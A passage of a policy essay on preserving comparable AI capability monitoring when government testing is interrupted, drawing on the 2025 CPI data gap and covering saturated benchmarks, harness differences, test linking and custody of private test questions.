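The disaster database gives this argument little support. Bloomberg reported Climate Central's plan in August 2025, three months after NOAA stopped updating the database, so officials are unlikely to have relied on it. Interest in a public version also continued after Climate Central hired Smith. That September, more than a dozen Democratic senators backed a bill to make NOAA restore the database. No Republican joined them, so the bill had little chance, but NBC News doesn't suggest that the private revival was the reason. The Gates Foundation likewise stepped in only after the Demographic and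 Health Surveys had lost their funding, and the decision to end the surveys surprised the foundation.

The food survey fits the argument better. When USDA ended its report, it said it would use "more timely and accurate data sets" where necessary. It did not name them, but a spokesperson later pointed to other federal and state surveys, which specialists considered inadequate substitutes. Officials could similarly cite an AI leaderboard to justify ending public monitoring, although the USDA case isn't evidence about private substitutes in particular.

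The case of FEWS NET suggests the opposite. The United Nations and its World Food Programme were already publishing their own hunger data when the administration suspended FEWS NET, yet the administration still restored the network. Aid workers told NPR that FEWS NET was better than the alternatives, partly because governments can pressure a system that needs their cooperation.

These cases can't settle the question for AI, because in most of them the private substitute came after the government had stopped, whereas private AI monitors are already well established. A list of closed programmes also leaves out any that survived because a private rival embarrassed the government into keeping up. The best evidence from AI is the June 2026 instruction to CAISI. The reported reason was national security, with no mention of private testers.

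Private groups can reduce the risk by being clear about what they can't do. METR or Epoch could list, next to each set of results, the models and abilities that only a government could have tested. Mark Mather of PRB, a population research organisation, advises supporters of the Demographic and Health Surveys to document what the work costs and keep the infrastructure ready, so that the US government can start paying again. A private AI monitor could do the same, using CAISI's published methods where possible and offering to hand the data series back to the government.

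Refusing to build substitutes to keep pressure on governments would be a serious risk. The administration ended the disaster database and the international surveys even though neither had a private replacement ready.

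## Keeping results comparable when a series is broken

Anyone who resumes an interrupted series, whether a new administration or a private group, must work out how the new results compare with the old ones. American statisticians faced this problem after a government shutdown stopped them from collecting prices in October 2025. They repaired most of the damage within six months, largely because they could go back to the same homes and ask about the rent again. AI testers often can't retest what they tested before, and what they measure changes much faster.

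### The missing price index

The consumer price index tracks inflation by comparing the prices of the same goods, services and rents from month to month. The 2025 US federal government shutdown lasted from 1 October to 12 November, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) did not collect October's prices afterwards. Its *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* says this was because its surveys don't rely on people remembering past prices, and because it lacked the staff to collect two months of data in two weeks.

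BLS had a written procedure for missing prices. Staff first try to estimate them from similar items in the same month. They had no October prices for similar items, so they used the last resort, carry-forward imputation, which repeats the last price collected. For most goods and services, this was September's price. BLS then compared November's prices with these repeated prices, so two months of price changes entered the calculation as one. It published no October index for most series, and its tables show a dash.

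Rents were harder to handle. BLS divides its sample of rented homes into six panels and surveys each one twice a year. It takes the sixth root of the panel's six-month rent change to get an average monthly change. BLS had last surveyed the October panel in April, so staff copied April's rents into October. This made the six-month change zero, so the rent index did not move.

Suppose the average rent in that panel was $1,000 in April 2025, would have been $1,018 in October, and reached $1,036 in April 2026.

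| Month | If BLS had collected October's rents | With April's rents carried forward |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | (1,018 ÷ 1,000)^(1/6), a rise of 0.30% | (1,000 ÷ 1,000)^(1/6), no change |
| April 2026 | (1,036 ÷ 1,018)^(1/6), a rise of 0.29% | (1,036 ÷ 1,000)^(1/6), a rise of 0.59% |

From November to March, the other five panels gave normal monthly changes, but BLS was adding them to an index that was too low. In April it surveyed the October panel again, so that month's calculation included a full year of rent increases and the index returned to the right level.

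*Counterfactual imputation approaches for the housing component of the October 2025 CPI* (Bowman and Brown, 2026) tests four other ways of filling the gap, such as using November's change or the panel's own past trend. Yearly rent inflation for March 2026 was 2.56% in the published figures and between 2.81% and 3.11% under the alternatives. By April, every method gave almost the same index.

Yearly inflation rates will take longer to recover. Prakken (2026) points out in *Lingering Hiccups in Shelter Cost Inflation* that any comparison starting in a month when the index was too low will overstate the increase. Yearly housing inflation was too low until March 2026, roughly right from April to September, and too high from October. It will not be free of the problem until April 2027, 18 months after the missing survey.

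The missing October 2025 figure also prevented BLS from calculating an annual inflation rate for October 2026. Its report of 10 November 2026, the first on consumer prices after the midterm elections, therefore did not include one (Cameron, 2026, *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*). According to The Rational Moderate's *Why October Has No 12-Month Inflation Rate This Year* (2026), the annual rate should return with the report due on 10 December.

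Some users needed a figure for October and estimated it in different ways, so the month now has several values. For inflation-linked bonds, the Treasury used the previous year's average to calculate a rise of 0.25% (Tipswatch, 2025). The Cleveland Fed, a regional branch of the central bank, used estimates from its forecasting model. BLS itself averaged the September and November indexes when it adjusted the series for seasonal patterns.

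BLS knew that rents had probably risen in October, but it followed its usual rule, partly because a new method chosen at the last minute could have looked like manipulation. This was a serious concern because Trump had accused its commissioner of manipulation a few months earlier. BLS was probably right, because the error was small and economists who knew the rule could allow for it.

### How much a gap hides

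If something doubles every *d* months, a gap of *g* months hides a change by a factor of 2^(*g*/*d*).

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, so differences in coding skill did not affect the comparison. The models' efficiency in using computing power for experiments had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a six-month gap in results would miss a fourfold increase. Six months is roughly the time since CAISI reportedly received the order to stop publishing.

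Prices change far more slowly. At September 2026's inflation rate of 3.7%, they would take about 19 years to double and would rise only 1.8% during a six-month gap in the data. A crude guess at a missing price index will therefore usually be close, while one at a missing AI result could be badly wrong.

The formula assumes that the doubling time stayed the same during the gap, which nobody can check without the missing results. The six-month change would be eightfold with a doubling time of two months, but only 2.8-fold with one of four months. *TasteVal* measures research skill, and other abilities, such as hacking, may improve at different rates.

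By the time AI testing resumes after a gap, developers may have retired some closed models, and the old test may have become too easy or its software may have changed.

### Tests that models outgrow

The UK AI Security Institute tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range based on a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no planted way in.

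Experts took five months to build Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test from the UK's AI Security Institute (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*). The institute had expected it to last "for a lot longer" than it did (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests (AI Security Institute, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*).

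This result is alarming for anyone who defends a network, but it is little help in measuring how far apart the models are. Zero Energy was too hard for Sol and too easy for both versions of Astra, so no model got an intermediate score. The next model can't score higher than 12 out of 12, though it could be faster or cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute can continue the series for a while by reporting time and cost alongside success.

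One new model can reach or approach the maximum score on several tests at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. CAISI and the British institute had used ExploitBench in July to assess Kimi K3. It can still show how far a weaker model is from a perfect score, but it can no longer measure progress among the most capable models.

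### The same model with different test software

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar computer games that a model has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs it, launched the test in March 2026, when the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a run that ARC Prize verified. That run used a different test setup, so its score is not directly comparable with the March scores.

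A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The adapted harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations so the model doesn't lose track of them.

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
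|---|---|---|
| Leading models, March 2026 | Under 1% | None reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The 70.3% comes from ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). In another post that month, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness. Anthropic's model is ahead when both use the same harness, but a reader who compares the 100% with the 79% will think OpenAI's is better at the games.

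The choice of harness had already caused a dispute in July. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% puzzled the model's developers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest messages when the record grew too long. On the public version of the games, Sol scored 13.3% with that harness and 38.3% after OpenAI changed both settings.

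If a newspaper compared Sol's 7.8% with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, the difference would be about 92 points. About 55 of those points come from the newer model, which scored 62.7% with the standard harness. The other 37 or so come from changing the harness.

A tester can't remove the adapted harness's effect by subtracting a fixed number of points, because the effect varies with the model's reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of this setting, which controls how long the model works on a problem. The adapted harness raised Astra's score by 80.5 points at low effort (from 17.5% to 98%) and by 35.9 points at maximum effort (from 62.7% to 98.6%).

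The standard harness treats all developers alike and makes results easier to compare over time. The adapted one is closer to how people actually use the models, which matters more for judging what an attacker could do. François Chollet, who devised the test, told The Decoder that different settings were acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with labels. A public monitor should probably do the same, and use the standard harness for its long-term series.

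### Linking an old test to a new one

When a test becomes too easy for models, staff can replace it without restarting the series if they give both tests to the same models. They can then use the shared results to convert scores from one test to the other, a method called linking.

Suppose model A scores 60 on the old test and 20 on the new one, and model B scores 80 and 50. Between A and B, the old score rises by 20 points and the new score by 30, so each point on the old test is worth 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 points on the new. Multiplying A's old score by 1.5 gives 90, which is 70 more than its new score of 20. The conversion is therefore:

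new = 1.5 × old − 70

A retired model that scored 70 on the old test would have scored about 1.5 × 70 − 70 = 35 on the new one. Staff can plot this estimate on the same chart as current models' scores.

The conversion is reasonable between the scores of the two shared models but gets worse outside that range. An old score of 40 converts to −10 on the new test, which is impossible. A new score of 90 converts to about 107 on the old test, because the old test had no questions hard enough for such a model. This is a particular problem in AI, where the next model is usually better than any that took both tests.

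Two shared models are also too few to reveal a mistake, since a straight line always passes exactly through two points. If B's true score on the new test was 56 instead of 50, the conversion becomes 1.8 × old − 88. An old score of 70 then converts to 38 instead of 35, and an old score of 90 converts to 74 instead of 65. With five or six shared models, staff could see that one did not fit the line.

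A link also fails when a test is too hard or too easy for the shared models. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reports results for two OpenAI models on the first two versions of the ARC test. On the first version, o3-mini scored 34.5% and o3 scored 53%, but both scored 3% on the second. A line through these results is flat, so it would convert every score on the first version to 3% on the second. ARC Prize treats scores below 5% on the second version as mostly noise. On a test that is too easy, two models that both score 100% may differ greatly in ability.

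Epoch AI, the private research institute, reduces some of these problems by linking many tests and models together. Its capabilities index gives each model an ability, *C*, and each test a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. The predicted score is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

If a model's ability equals the test's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. With a slope of 1, the predicted score rises to 88% for a model two units above the difficulty, 98% at four units and 99.8% at six. The curve is nearly flat at the top, so scores close to 100% provide little information. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores.

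This method can place two models on the same scale even if they were never given the same test, as long as other models connect them. A model from 2023 may share a test with one from 2024, which shares another test with one from 2026. A long enough interruption can break this chain. If a centre closes for a year and its successor gives new tests only to new models, nothing connects the two sets of results, and the index can't be used to compare the old models with the new ones.

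The index also gives each model a single score. A model that improves at mathematics but not at hacking would score higher, which could mislead someone tracking the risk of cyberattacks. A monitoring programme would do better to keep a separate scale for each dangerous ability, though each scale would then have fewer tests and models to link its results.

### What a successor needs

The most useful preparation is for staff to run the old and new tests on the same models for an overlap period. They should start while the leading model scores perhaps 60% or 70% on the old test, because by 95% the old test reveals little. The models should range from weak to strong. Open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 are the most reliable choice because no developer can withdraw them, but staff also need at least one leading closed model to link the two tests at the top of the scale.

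Testing the same models with both the old and new methods can be expensive. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra 12 times on one test, at six levels of effort with two harnesses, which cost about $359,000 at list prices. That is 3.6% of CAISI's yearly budget of about $10 million. One run with each harness at maximum effort cost about $43,000, so a small centre could afford to test several shared models if it always used the same level of effort.

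Testers need an agreement with the developer to keep using a closed model after it leaves the market. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but that promise does not oblige it to let anyone test them. The agreement could require the developer to make the exact version available to the centre, or its successor, for a few weeks each year. The developer would keep the weights, so the government would not have to protect them from theft.

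Staff also need to preserve the test code and settings. ARC Prize's testing policy is a good example to follow. ARC Prize publishes its code and, for each model, a file that records its name, effort level and length limits. For ARC-AGI-3 it also publishes game replays, so outsiders can see what the model did. For a cyber range, staff would have to store a complete copy of the simulated network securely, since volunteer archivists can't access the network.

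The record should include mistakes. A setup error on Zero Energy gave the models extra starting access. Correcting it would make the range harder, so a successor that didn't know the error had affected the earlier runs might judge the next model weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra when it was just as capable.

Private test questions also need protection. ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to retain its private questions, but accepts that some may leak over time because testers have to send them to the companies' computers. It checks for leaks by comparing scores on public and private questions, and it replaces the whole test roughly once a year. NIST launched its own platform in July 2026, which uses exclusive data to grade models, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

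If one agency holds the only copy of such questions, closing the agency can end the series. A second custodian should therefore hold a full copy, ideally under a different authority. CAISI could use the British institute for material the two governments can share, and an FFRDC for classified questions, although the FFRDC would depend on the same government. A second copy creates another place from which the questions could leak. Encrypting it and requiring both custodians to unlock it would reduce this risk, but either one could then block a successor's access. A better rule might let the second custodian open the copy alone if the first misses two publication dates.

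Finally, the programme needs written rules for gaps and changes, agreed before anyone knows whose results they will affect. BLS could defend its treatment of October 2025 because it had documented the method in advance. An AI centre should not carry old data forward as BLS did, because repeating a six-month-old score would make progress seem to stop. It would be safer to leave the result blank and publish any estimate separately, with a range.

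Rules also need updating. ARC Prize's policy limits spending to $10,000 a run, but each of the 12 GPT-6 Astra runs cost more than $17,000. This may not have affected the results, but a successor who followed the written limit would have stopped each run early and got different scores.

Changes to definitions need as much care as changes to tests. H.R. 9363 would let CAISI's director revise which AI systems the centre covers. Congress could require staff to report on both the old and new groups of models for two rounds after any revision, so that a director could not immediately remove a group with alarming results from the reports.
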